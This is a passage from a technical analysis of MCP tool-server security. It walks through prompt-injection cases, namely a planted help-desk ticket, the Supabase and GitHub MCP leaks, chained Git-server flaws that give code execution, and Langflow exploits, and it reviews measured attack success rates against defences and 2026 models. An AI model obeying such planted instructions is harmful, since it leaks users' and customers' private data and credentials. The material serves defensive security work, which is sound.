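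Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports OX's claim that the flaw could affect 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 public servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download count reflects how widely developers use the software, but it can't establish how many installations let an outsider influence the launch command, which this attack requires. OX has stronger evidence from six live services, belonging to companies with paying customers, on which its researchers ran commands. It also found around ten flaws, rated high or critical, in individual projects.

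According to OX, Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour and declined to change the protocol. It said developers were responsible for sanitising the input, and that a user must approve the change to the configuration file before anything runs. It later updated its security policy to advise caution with adapters that launch local servers.

Anthropic's reply makes sense for a program on someone's laptop, because the person who chooses the command owns the machine and could run the same command without MCP. The client also has to run the command before reporting an error, since it can't check whether a program is a tool server without starting it. GPT Researcher is different because the person filling in the field may be a stranger to the machine's owner. The command then crosses a trust boundary, and the owner never approves it.

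If Anthropic is right, every developer who connects a web form to this function has to notice the boundary and guard it. OX doubts that tens of thousands of developers will manage this, and a flaw in Langflow supports that doubt. Langflow can also launch local tool servers, and its developers had recognized the danger and blocked callers from passing a list of dangerous environment settings to those servers. The list omitted three settings that affect how the shell behaves, which let someone without an account run code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-12940* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

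If OX is right, the development kits should reject unsafe commands by default. That would help, but the kits can't easily distinguish safe commands from unsafe ones. Even a short list of approved programs might not be enough, because common launchers such as `npx` download and run whichever package the caller names. Blocking these launchers would break many legitimate servers.

Anthropic seems right that launching a program is not a vulnerability in itself, but OX is right that the function is too easy to misuse. Neither position justifies letting a web application accept launch commands from its users. The administrator can define the servers in advance and let users pick one by name, so that no user's text becomes part of a command. For the help desk's local database server, the equivalent check is to find out who can edit the assistant's configuration file.

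### Langflow's repeated failures

Langflow appears so often here because it combines several risky functions. Users build flows from components that can contain Python code, so it runs code by design. It also launches local tool servers, offers flows as tools to other AI applications through MCP, and often stores passwords and API keys for the systems it connects to. An attacker who gets past its login may therefore be able to run code without exploiting another flaw.

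On 28 October 2026 IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, published a bulletin on four flaws in versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that two of them scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity and required no account. One of these let an attacker bypass authentication, and the other let an attacker run code. IBM described one of the four flaws as an incomplete repair of the control on automatic login, a setting that makes every visitor an administrator without asking for a password. The setting was on by default in version 1.12.8, although a code comment warned developers to use it only in development.

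According to IBM's bulletin, an attacker could run code "through model context protocol tool enumeration", which is puzzling because listing a server's tools shouldn't normally run anything. Trent (2026) suggests a plausible sequence of steps in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*. The attacker gets an administrator's session through automatic login and asks Langflow for its tools, which include some for creating and running flows. The attacker then creates a flow that contains Python code and has Langflow run it. In that case, the attacker would use tool listing to find the dangerous functions, then call them in the normal way.

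Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools, already has a module that connects to Langflow's MCP address without credentials and lists the tools available there, but doesn't run code. Its author tested it with automatic login turned on. IBM doesn't say whether servers with that setting off are also vulnerable, so turning it off is no substitute for upgrading to version 1.13.0, the only fixed release as of early November. As of 30 October, the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) included six other Langflow flaws, but neither of the two rated 9.8.

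The earlier flaws show that fixing one endpoint can leave the same danger at another. In 2025 attackers exploited a Langflow endpoint that ran submitted code without a login. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) describes how the developers then required a login for that endpoint. The public-flow flaw of March 2026 let attackers reach the same Python function through a different endpoint. The security firm Sysdig saw the first attacks within 20 hours of the advisory, before anyone had published a working exploit, so monthly security updates would have been too slow to prevent them.

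Another flaw in Langflow was a missing ownership check, the kind that stops one customer of a billing website from opening another's invoice. Langflow accepted the identifier of a flow without checking whether the caller owned it, so anyone with an account could run another user's flow. Sysdig saw an attacker exploit this in June 2026, and CISA told federal agencies in July to fix it within days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026). On a server with one user, the flaw gave nothing new to an attacker who could already run code. It was more serious on a shared platform, where separating customers into different sandboxes didn't help because the platform ran the victim's flow with the victim's credentials.

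A missing ownership check is one of the oldest mistakes in web security, and the fix is to compare the flow's owner with the caller before running the flow. But after gaining access to other users' flows, the attacker added a prompt to "leak api keys" and didn't have to search a database for the stored credentials.

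## Tracing how text the model reads becomes a server action

The attacker who told Langflow's model to leak its API keys had an account on the server and could write to the model directly. Most outsiders can't do that, but they can attempt an indirect prompt injection by planting instructions in something the model will read later. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's screening model to approve it for interview. The technique is older than MCP, and the term appears in the title of a 2023 paper by Greshake and colleagues, which *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) cites.

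The attack works because a model receives its whole context as one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and produces its output by repeatedly predicting the next token. Hosts usually mark which parts came from the company, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. But the marks are part of the same sequence, and nothing outside the model's own prediction stops a sentence in a tool result from affecting the output as an instruction would. A planted instruction therefore has some probability of working.

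The help-desk assistant couldn't answer tickets if their text had no effect on the calls that followed. In ticket 4182, for example, the model used the address in Dana's message to look up her record.

### A planted ticket, hop by hop

Suppose an attacker submits ticket 4190 through the company's public support form. Most of the ticket is an ordinary complaint about a late parcel, but in one paragraph, worded like a note on support procedure, the attacker asks whoever handles the ticket to look up the customer dana@example.com and include her full record in the reply so that two accounts can be merged.

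The attacker needs Dana's email address, but no password and no access to either tool server. They don't need to know that the `query_customers` tool exists, because the model turns the request into a call that fits the tool's schema. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data through web requests, compares this with server-side request forgery. The classic attack requires control of a request's parameters, while plain-language instructions can work unchanged on many tools.

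An employee now types "Please deal with ticket 4190." If the model follows the planted paragraph, this happens:

| Hop | What happens | What a server can observe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker submits the ticket | The public form receives a customer's message that contains no code |
| 2 | The model generates a `read_ticket` call | The ticket server receives a valid token and an existing ticket number |
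| 3 | The host adds the ticket to the context and runs the model again | Neither tool server receives anything |
| 4 | The model generates a `query_customers` call with Dana's address | The database server receives a well-formed address from the assistant, which may look up any customer |
| 5 | The host adds Dana's record to the context | Neither tool server receives anything |
| 6 | The model generates a `send_reply` call with Dana's record in the message | The ticket server receives a valid token, an existing ticket and a recipient who is the ticket's author |

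The model starts pursuing the attacker's goal between two requests, while the host is running it, and neither server logs the change. The database server could hardly do better, because it never receives the ticket and so can't detect that the complaint was about a parcel or that Dana didn't send it. The ticket server has both the ticket and the reply, but without the customer database it can't determine whose order history the reply contains. A rule that replies may go only to the ticket's author would block a copy to an outside accountant, but it doesn't help here because the author is the attacker.

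Only the host has both the ticket and the database query, so it could compare the ticket's sender with the address in the query and stop when they differ. That check would block ticket 4190, but it would also block a customer who writes from a work address about an order they placed with a personal one. Someone has to write a rule for which lookups a ticket justifies, since neither the protocol nor the credential contains one.

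Server developers don't usually need such a rule, and Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, explain why. They study multi-tenant services, where a caller typically names the tenant, or customer organisation, whose data it wants, and the service checks that the caller is entitled to that tenant. This is enough if the caller's program code determines the choice, but a model makes it from a context that outsiders can write to. If $E(p)$ is the set of tenants that a person $p$ may access, a successful injection can reach

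$$\text{Reachable}(p) = \bigcup_{t \in E(p)} \text{Rows}(t)$$

or in words, all the data of every tenant on that person's list, however narrow the task was. For someone who manages one hotel, that changes little. For someone who manages a portfolio of them, one planted message can expose the whole portfolio.

Baig and colleagues tested this with eight model configurations. All 26 times a model asked for a tenant outside its task, a correctly written entitlement check allowed the request, because the user was entitled to that tenant. The result doesn't show how often models make such requests.

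Each additional agent adds a step between the text that causes an action and the server that performs it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the agent forwards that request to a finance agent without the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool then receives a valid credential and executes the request. The final service can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that an email caused the first agent to exceed the user's instructions.

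David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their wording, so failed or odd tool calls could reveal earlier attempts. Looking for such calls would help less at the help desk, because if the model ignores the planted paragraph and answers the complaint about the parcel, there is no failed call to find. The attacker can then send another ticket the next day.

### Attacks in which every component works as designed

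Two public demonstrations follow nearly the same path as ticket 4190. A team at General Analysis created the Supabase demonstration, which the Coalition for Secure AI cites. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the team's scenario, in which a developer asks the code editor Cursor to list the latest support tickets. Cursor connects to the database through an account called `service_role`. This account is exempt from row-level security, the rules Supabase normally uses to determine which rows each database user can read.

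In one of the tickets, the attacker has written a message asking the assistant to post the contents of a private table, `integration_tokens`, as a new message in the same ticket. The assistant reads the table and posts the contents, and the attacker opens the ticket to collect them. Every query is valid SQL from an account with permission to run it.

Supabase objected in its reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), that row-level security had remained fully enforced, but acknowledged that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Willison's description and Supabase's objection are compatible, because the database applied its rules correctly and those rules exempt `service_role`. A system open to the attack would therefore pass an assessor's test of row-level security, since the exposure depends on which account the assistant uses.

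Willison points out that Supabase's read-only mode would have removed the attacker's way of getting the data out, because the assistant could not have written it to the ticket. The assistant could still read the private table into its context, though, and then leak the contents through any other connected tool that sends messages.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack through GitHub that needs no database. GitHub hosts code in public and private repositories, and any GitHub user can report a problem with a public repository by opening an issue. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner set up an account with both kinds of repository and planted an issue in a public one. The account's user then asked Claude 4 Opus, through Claude Desktop, to look at that repository's open issues.

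The planted issue didn't look much like an attack. The text, which Willison quotes in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, praised the project, said the author deserved more recognition, and suggested reading the README files of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter. The model read the private repositories and then opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the public one, where anyone could read the names of the user's private projects, their plan to move to South America, and their salary.

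Invariant Labs calls this a critical vulnerability affecting GitHub's MCP server, but says in the same post that the server's code has no flaw and that GitHub can't fix the problem with a patch. Someone who reads only the headline would look for a fixed version that doesn't exist. heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* likewise reports that the attack uses no bug in the server, which can read private repositories because it works with the user's own account. The server did what that account allowed, and at another time the same user might well want a model to read those repositories and propose a change based on them.

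Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, which gives them a chance to stop the attack. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would avoid the leak, but that the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow". A user who does check has a decent clue that something is wrong, because a question about one public repository shouldn't require reading private ones. The employee in the ticket 4190 example has less evidence, because looking up a customer and replying to a ticket are exactly the calls they would expect, and only the address in the query is wrong.

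Willison calls the combination behind both demonstrations the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. In both cases a single server supplied all three. At the help desk they are spread over two servers, so a review of either server alone would miss the combination.

Both demonstrations used systems that the researchers had set up or imagined. Supabase said in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. That is mildly reassuring, but a victim of this attack would have little reason to notice it, because the logs would contain only permitted queries.

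### Attacks in which the model delivers an argument to a flawed server

An attacker can also use the model to exploit a bug. The best-documented example is `mcp-server-git`, Anthropic's official tool server for Git, the program most developers use to record versions of their code. The client starts this server on the developer's machine, and the `--repository` setting specifies which repository it should work on.

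Because such a server has no network address, an outsider can't send it a request. He et al. write that flaws in the code of MCP servers can be exploited without a language model, which is true of servers on the internet but much less so here. Without a model, an attacker would first have to take over the client, which would already let them read the developer's files. With a model, an attacker only has to influence what the assistant reads, such as a README file, an issue or a web page, according to Yarden Porat of Cyata, the security firm that found the flaws (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026).

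There were three flaws. The table draws on Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* for the mistakes and on GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* for two of the fixes:

| Flaw | Mistake | What a caller could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68145 | The server never compared the path in a tool call with the `--repository` setting | Work on any Git repository that the server's account could reach | Work out both full paths and check that one lies inside the other |
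| CVE-2025-68143 | The `git_init` tool accepted any folder | Turn any folder into a Git repository | Remove the tool |
| CVE-2025-68144 | `git_diff` and `git_checkout` passed their arguments straight to Git | Add options to the Git command | Reject arguments that begin with a dash, and check that the rest refer to something in the repository |

The two path mistakes are more serious together. The missing check alone gives access only to folders that are already Git repositories, but `git_init` could turn any folder into one, including the folder where a developer keeps the keys for logging in to other machines. The other Git tools could then load those files into the model's context. Cyata notes that this doesn't send them anywhere, so an attacker would still need a second tool to get them out. An attacker could also have the model commit a file on one branch, or line of versions, and then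 switch to another branch that lacks it. Git would remove the file from the folder but keep a copy in its records.

He and colleagues appear to be wrong about the `git_diff` flaw. They describe it as command injection through a shell, with an example in which extra commands follow the argument, while Cyata describes a way to overwrite files. In the official catalogue entry, MITRE's record for CVE-2025-68144 (2025), GitHub classifies the flaw as argument injection rather than shell command injection, which supports Cyata's account. Git treats an argument that starts with a dash as an option, and one of its options writes the output of a comparison to a file of the caller's choice. The output is usually empty, so the chosen file ends up empty too, which is why Cyata calls the result deletion.

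The two mistakes need different fixes. He and colleagues advise developers to avoid the shell and call a library instead, which is the usual defence against command injection. But the code that Cyata published already calls a Git library, so that advice alone would have left this flaw in place. Without a shell, punctuation can't start a second command, but Git still interprets its own options. OSV's *git-mcp-server 2.15.1 Argument Injection via Git Ref Parameters* (2026) describes the same missing check for a leading dash in a different Git server in September 2026. Shell injection also occurs in this kind of software. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cyanheads/Git-Mcp-Server package* (2025) covers a Git server that built shell commands directly from its input.

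Severity ratings for the official server's flaws also differ. He and colleagues label all three critical. GitHub scores the `git_diff` flaw 6.3 out of 10, or medium, while GitLab scores it 7.1, or high, under an older version of the scoring system. For `git_init`, The Hacker News reports 8.8 under the older system, while the database OSV (2025) lists it as moderate. If the two lower ratings are right, at most 19 of the 24 flaws in He and colleagues' collection are high or critical, not the 21 they report.

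None of the three flaws alone lets an attacker run code, so Cyata combined the Git server with Anthropic's filesystem server, which lets a model read and write files. Many code editors have a similar ability built in. The researchers first considered hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, but Git runs a hook only if the file has permission to execute, and the filesystem server couldn't grant that permission. Filters don't have this restriction. A filter is a command, named in a repository's configuration file, that Git runs on files as it adds them to the next version.

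The model would therefore create a repository with `git_init` in a folder that the filesystem server could write to. It would then use the filesystem server to save a script and a configuration file defining a filter that runs it. A routine `git_add` call would make Git run the script with the developer's privileges. The filesystem server works correctly in this sequence, writing only where it is allowed to, and Git runs filters by design, so testing the filesystem server alone would not reveal the problem.

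Anthropic took almost six months to fix these flaws. Cyata reported the path problems on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic's vulnerability-reporting programme marked them as informative the next day. A second report in July added the `git_diff` flaw and the route to code execution. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it in September, and committed a fix on 17 December. Cyata doesn't say why the first report was marked as informative. Anthropic may have assumed that only the developer would call the program, in which case the path problems would just let people open their own files. Users should run version 2025.12.18 or later, since GitLab and Cyata both treat earlier versions as vulnerable, although the official entry for `git_diff` lists 2025.12.17.

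In these cases, unlike in the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations, the server can detect the attack from the request itself, which contains a path outside the permitted folder or a reference that starts with a dash. Ordinary input validation stops such a request even when the model follows the planted text. The model could still commit a bad change inside the permitted repository, because that request would look like any other.

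### Is the model a confused deputy?

Security researchers often describe these attacks as confused deputy problems. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in a system folder so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

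The compiler had permission to write to that file, but the user didn't. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's permissions, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. He considered having the compiler check file names, but a fixed list would miss sensitive files added later, and a ban on the whole folder would block people with a legitimate reason to write there.

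The help desk has the same basic arrangement. The attacker supplies an address, and the assistant looks it up in a customer database that the attacker can't query. Some differences between the two cases affect the defence. Hardy's user ran the compiler directly, while the author of ticket 4190 never calls the assistant. Hardy's user also controlled only a file name, and the compiler wrote debugging output as it always did. Planted text, by contrast, can influence which tool the model calls, in what order and how many times, as well as the arguments.

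*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition of a confused deputy, in which the logged-in user lacks access to a resource, but the agent has access and uses it on the user's behalf. For example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches it with administrator rights. The GitHub demonstration doesn't fit this definition because the user was allowed to read their private repositories. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions would fix the salary case but not the GitHub case. An assessor should therefore check both whether the user could have made each call and whether the user wanted it.

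*Silent Egress* traces the confusion to the agent's inability to reliably separate a user's request from instructions on a web page it fetches for that user. The agent has only one user to serve, whereas in Hardy's case it was unclear whom the compiler was serving when it opened a file.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, which both identifies a resource and grants access to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. A user with no capability for the billing file couldn't pass one to the compiler. Baig and colleagues argue that this remedy wouldn't work for a model because it assumes a deputy that reliably uses each authority for its proper purpose. Their "stochastic deputy" has more authority than the current request needs, may choose differently when given the same input, and receives instructions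 and data through a single channel. Testing can't certify such a deputy, since a model that passes a thousand trials may still fail the next one.

This objection is right about an assistant that holds capabilities for every customer's record, because planted text could lead the model to use the one for Dana's. It is weaker if ordinary code gives the assistant a capability only for the ticket writer's record, because then no wording in ticket 4190 could produce Dana's. Baig and colleagues' own design follows the same idea by taking the tenant from a signed credential instead of the tool's arguments. So Hardy's remedy still seems useful, as long as the model doesn't decide which capabilities it gets.

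Some of these attacks also involve more than one confused deputy. The Git server resembles Hardy's compiler more closely than any model does, because it opened a location named by its caller, using its own authority, without checking whether the caller should be able to use it. Developers can fix that kind of confusion with a path check. David C, by contrast, calls models "inherently confusable" and recommends designing around this with safeguards that don't depend on the model.

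Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* relates freedom from the kind of attack Hardy described to information-flow integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input shouldn't influence trusted actions. The planted ticket 4190 violates integrity in this sense, even though nobody altered a stored file or a message in transit. But Dana's honest ticket also influenced a database query, so a strict version of the rule would stop the help desk from working. A workable version has to distinguish allowed influences, such as the choice of an order number, from forbidden ones, such as the choice of another customer.

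### Where the web analogies end

Web developers already defend against several attacks that use planted content to act with someone else's authority. Cross-site request forgery is the closest to the borrowed login, but the attacker has to supply the right address and fields when writing the page, and the browser's same-origin policy usually stops that page from reading the response. A misled model fills in the fields itself, receives the response, and can use it in the next call. In ticket 4190, the attacker got Dana's record this way, which an ordinary forged request would not have allowed.

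Anthropic's *ANT-2026-SXD0NN2P · supabase/supabase* describes a flaw in Supabase Studio, the platform's web dashboard. When a victim loads a page whose address contains a crafted filter, the dashboard pastes the filter into a database query and runs it with the service role against the victim's own database. The victim and level of privilege are much the same as in the Cursor ticket demonstration, and in both cases the attacker never logs in. The dashboard's developers can remove the problem by never inserting the filter into the query as raw text, but Cursor's developers have no equivalent line of code to change because the assistant is supposed to read the tickets.

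Supabase calls the ticket attack "stored prompt injection", after stored cross-site scripting, in which someone leaves a script in a comment or profile, the website saves it, and the script later runs in the browser of another person who opens the page. In both attacks, the attacker may be long gone by the time someone opens the page or ticket, and the damage depends on what that person can do. But the defence against cross-site scripting does not work on tickets. Browsers follow a fixed grammar that determines which characters begin a script, so a website can encode those characters and the browser will display them as text. A request to merge two accounts has no special characters to encode. If the company encoded the whole ticket in some other way, the model would either decode it and be exposed to the request again, or be unable to answer the customer.

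The attack on a flawed server most resembles second-order SQL injection. A website accepts a user name that contains a fragment of SQL and stores it safely. Later, another part of the system, such as a monthly report, pastes the stored name into a new query, and the fragment runs. The report's developer trusted the name because it came from the company's own database. A tool developer can make the same mistake by trusting an argument because it came from the company's own assistant. For a tool with a fixed query, such as `query_customers`, the standard fix of keeping the query separate from the address fully prevents the injection, even if the model copied the address from a hostile ticket.

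That fix does not apply to the Supabase demonstration. The tool is designed to run whatever SQL the model writes, so there is no fixed query to keep separate from the attacker's text. A developer can only replace the tool with narrower ones or restrict the account that runs the SQL.

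## Estimating how often planted instructions succeed

In both SQL injection and prompt injection, an attacker's text acts as an instruction. Developers can rule out SQL injection in a given query, but nobody has found a way to rule out prompt injection in a model that reads untrusted text, so developers try to make it rarer. Assessors therefore have to judge how often attacks succeed, which ordinary server testing seldom requires.

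### Why a parameterised query is a complete fix

Suppose a customer's address is o'hara@example.com, which is a valid email address. A developer can write the database lookup in two ways:

```python
# Pasted together: the address becomes part of the command
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")

# Parameterised: the address travels separately
db.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?", (email,))
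```

In the pasted version, the database receives a single string and uses the quotation marks to find where the address starts and ends. It reads the apostrophe as the closing mark, so it treats `o` as the whole address and parses the rest as SQL. O'Hara's address only causes an error, but an attacker would put valid SQL after the apostrophe.

In the parameterised version, the database interprets the command while the question mark is still an empty placeholder. The command can only search one table for rows with a matching address. The database then receives the address and compares it with the stored values without interpreting it as SQL. No address can add a command or change the condition, so the developer doesn't have to predict what attackers will try.

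A placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name, and a developer who forgets to use one leaves that query open to injection. Placeholders also don't check whether the caller is allowed to see O'Hara's record. But in a query that placeholders protect, the chance of a successful injection is zero, however many times an attacker tries.

### The NCSC's argument that models have no equivalent

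David C argued in December 2025 that developers shouldn't expect a fix like this for prompt injection. Classic injection flaws have complete fixes because the underlying machine can treat instructions and data differently. Some ARM processors, for example, tag memory with its purpose and enforce the separation. Unlike the database, a language model has no stage that fixes the company's instructions before Dana's ticket arrives.

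He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. They can reduce its likelihood and impact, but a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also advises buyers to be wary of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI also admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

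This argument explains why nobody can promise a rate of zero, but it doesn't establish what the rate is. The rate could still be one success in ten attempts or one in ten million, and a company would make very different decisions in each case.

Marking untrusted text, training models to prioritize some instructions, and running a detector for planted instructions can each lower the success rate. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder but warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

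### Published defences against attackers who adapt

Researchers often test these defences with a fixed collection of attacks, but a real attacker can see that an attempt failed and change the wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt in this way. Some of the defences address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output, and the rest address prompt injection.

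Their automated attacks all work as a loop. A program proposes some text, runs it against the defended model, scores the result and uses the score to write the next version. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original papers, but the adaptive attacks got above 90% against most of them. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
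|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task again without the user's request and looks for repeated tool calls | 95% |

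Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The MELON figure is for attackers who know how the defence works. Attackers without that knowledge succeeded 76% of the time.

One text that succeeded against Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a step the assistant had to complete before the user's task. The planted paragraph in ticket 4190 similarly presents looking up Dana's record as support procedure. Repeating "Please deal with ticket 4190" at the end wouldn't help much, since a model that follows the paragraph is still dealing with the ticket.

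Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

The researchers used a great deal of computing power and feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores, which someone using a support form would not see. These rates therefore do not predict how often a hostile support ticket would succeed. The researchers were testing whether a determined attacker could break each defence, and most could be broken, so the low rates in the original papers were poor evidence of security.

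A defence that sits outside the model and restricts its tool calls may hold up better. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adaptive attack on one such system succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack, although the adaptive figure comes from a single hand-written attack.

### Rates for the 2026 models

Nasr and colleagues point out that training an image classifier to withstand attacks has worked only when the developers kept generating new attacks during training. OpenAI now does something similar with language models, and trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect injections that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79% per attempt, which means the success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI ran these tests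 itself with attackers from the GPT-Red programme, so other kinds of attack could succeed more often.

OpenAI also used a benchmark of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, a security-testing company that selected them from its public contests, in which people try to mislead AI agents. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one attack succeeding in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

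Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as an agent that operates a web browser. Without safeguards and with extended thinking on, attacks succeeded 3.70% of the time, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios, which must be the result with safeguards on.

Two groups have since tested attackers that adapt. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with injections mostly from real websites and had other models revise them after each failure. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used 16 AI agents that shared notes and could make up to 320 attempts between them.

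| Model under attack | Attacker | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected Gray Swan contest attacks | Up to 15 per scenario | On | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | Per attempt | Off | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test | 129 scenarios | On | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacker | Up to 64 per task | None | 30.66% |
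| GPT-5.5 | Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacker | Up to 64 per task | None | 65.23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues' swarm | Up to 150 per scenario | Off | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues' swarm | Up to 320 per scenario | Off | 34% |

The table can't be used to rank the models because the tests differ too much. Even two results from Gray Swan may not be comparable. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for attack success, which are 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts against Opus 5, and 20.0% within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as safe.

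Chen and colleagues tested attacks on seven models using the same 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, but after up to 64 attempts the range was 30.66% to 95.41%. Rates were lower when the attacker needed the agent to change something, such as a file or a message, rather than just give a wrong answer. In those cases, the rate was 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. These lower rates are probably the better guide for a tool server, but the distinction between actions and answers is weaker at the help desk, where the assistant emails its answers to customers.

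Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately used harmless goals. In one scenario, an assistant booking a tutoring session encounters a planted instruction to record someone's blood pressure as well. An attack counted as successful only if the model called the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments. A model might refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, but the harmless goals are realistic for the help desk, where looking up a customer and sending a reply are routine actions.

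Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks much better when the attacker was less capable. Swarms running on Gemini 3.6 Flash or 3.7 Flash did not succeed in any of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts, whereas one running on Argon itself succeeded in 13. As an attacker, Argon was better at making the attacker's tool call look like a step that the user's task depended on, the same trick that defeated Prompt Sandwiching.

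Kurakin and colleagues conclude that better models will produce better attacks. That seems right, but their figures also suggest that defence has improved overall. All 150 attempts failed in 17% of scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked itself, compared with 87% when Argon did the same. Resistance also depends on the model. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, withstood all 320 of Argon's attempts in only 1% of scenarios.

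Google had switched off the defences it normally places around Gemini, so attacks should succeed less often against its customers. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of the swarm still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

An outsider attacking the help desk would also have less information than the swarm, which received a score after every attempt. They could practise on their own copy of the assistant if they knew which model it used, but they would have to guess the company's instructions. Submitting 320 strange tickets to the real help desk might attract attention.

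### What detectors cost

A detector that flags every ticket would catch every attack, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for injections in web pages, it wrongly flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of clean pages, depending on the page format. A small detector they trained for the task wrongly flagged 1.35% to 7.40%. If those rates carried over to tickets, a help desk that receives 1,000 honest tickets a day would have to review about 140 to 150 false alarms a day if it used Astra, or 14 to 74 if it used the small detector.

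False alarms can also stop an assistant from completing ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences for AI agents, the detector PIGuard cut the success rate of fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%. But the agent completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%, and an adaptive attacker still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave models the same page twice, once to classify and once while carrying out a user's task. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection when asked to classify the page. A company that wants detection should therefore run it as a separate step before the assistant starts work, rather than assume that a model good at detecting attacks will also resist them.

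The wording of the employee's request may also matter. *AutoDojo* found that attacks succeeded more often when users left more of the decision to the agent. In a set of banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, the success rate was 66.7% for the most open-ended requests and 13.9% for fully specified ones. "Please deal with ticket 4190" leaves nearly every decision to the agent, while "Tell the customer when the parcel for this order will arrive" would leave less for a planted paragraph to influence.

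### From one attempt to a hundred

A rate of 1% per attempt sounds low, but outsiders can often try again for free. If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

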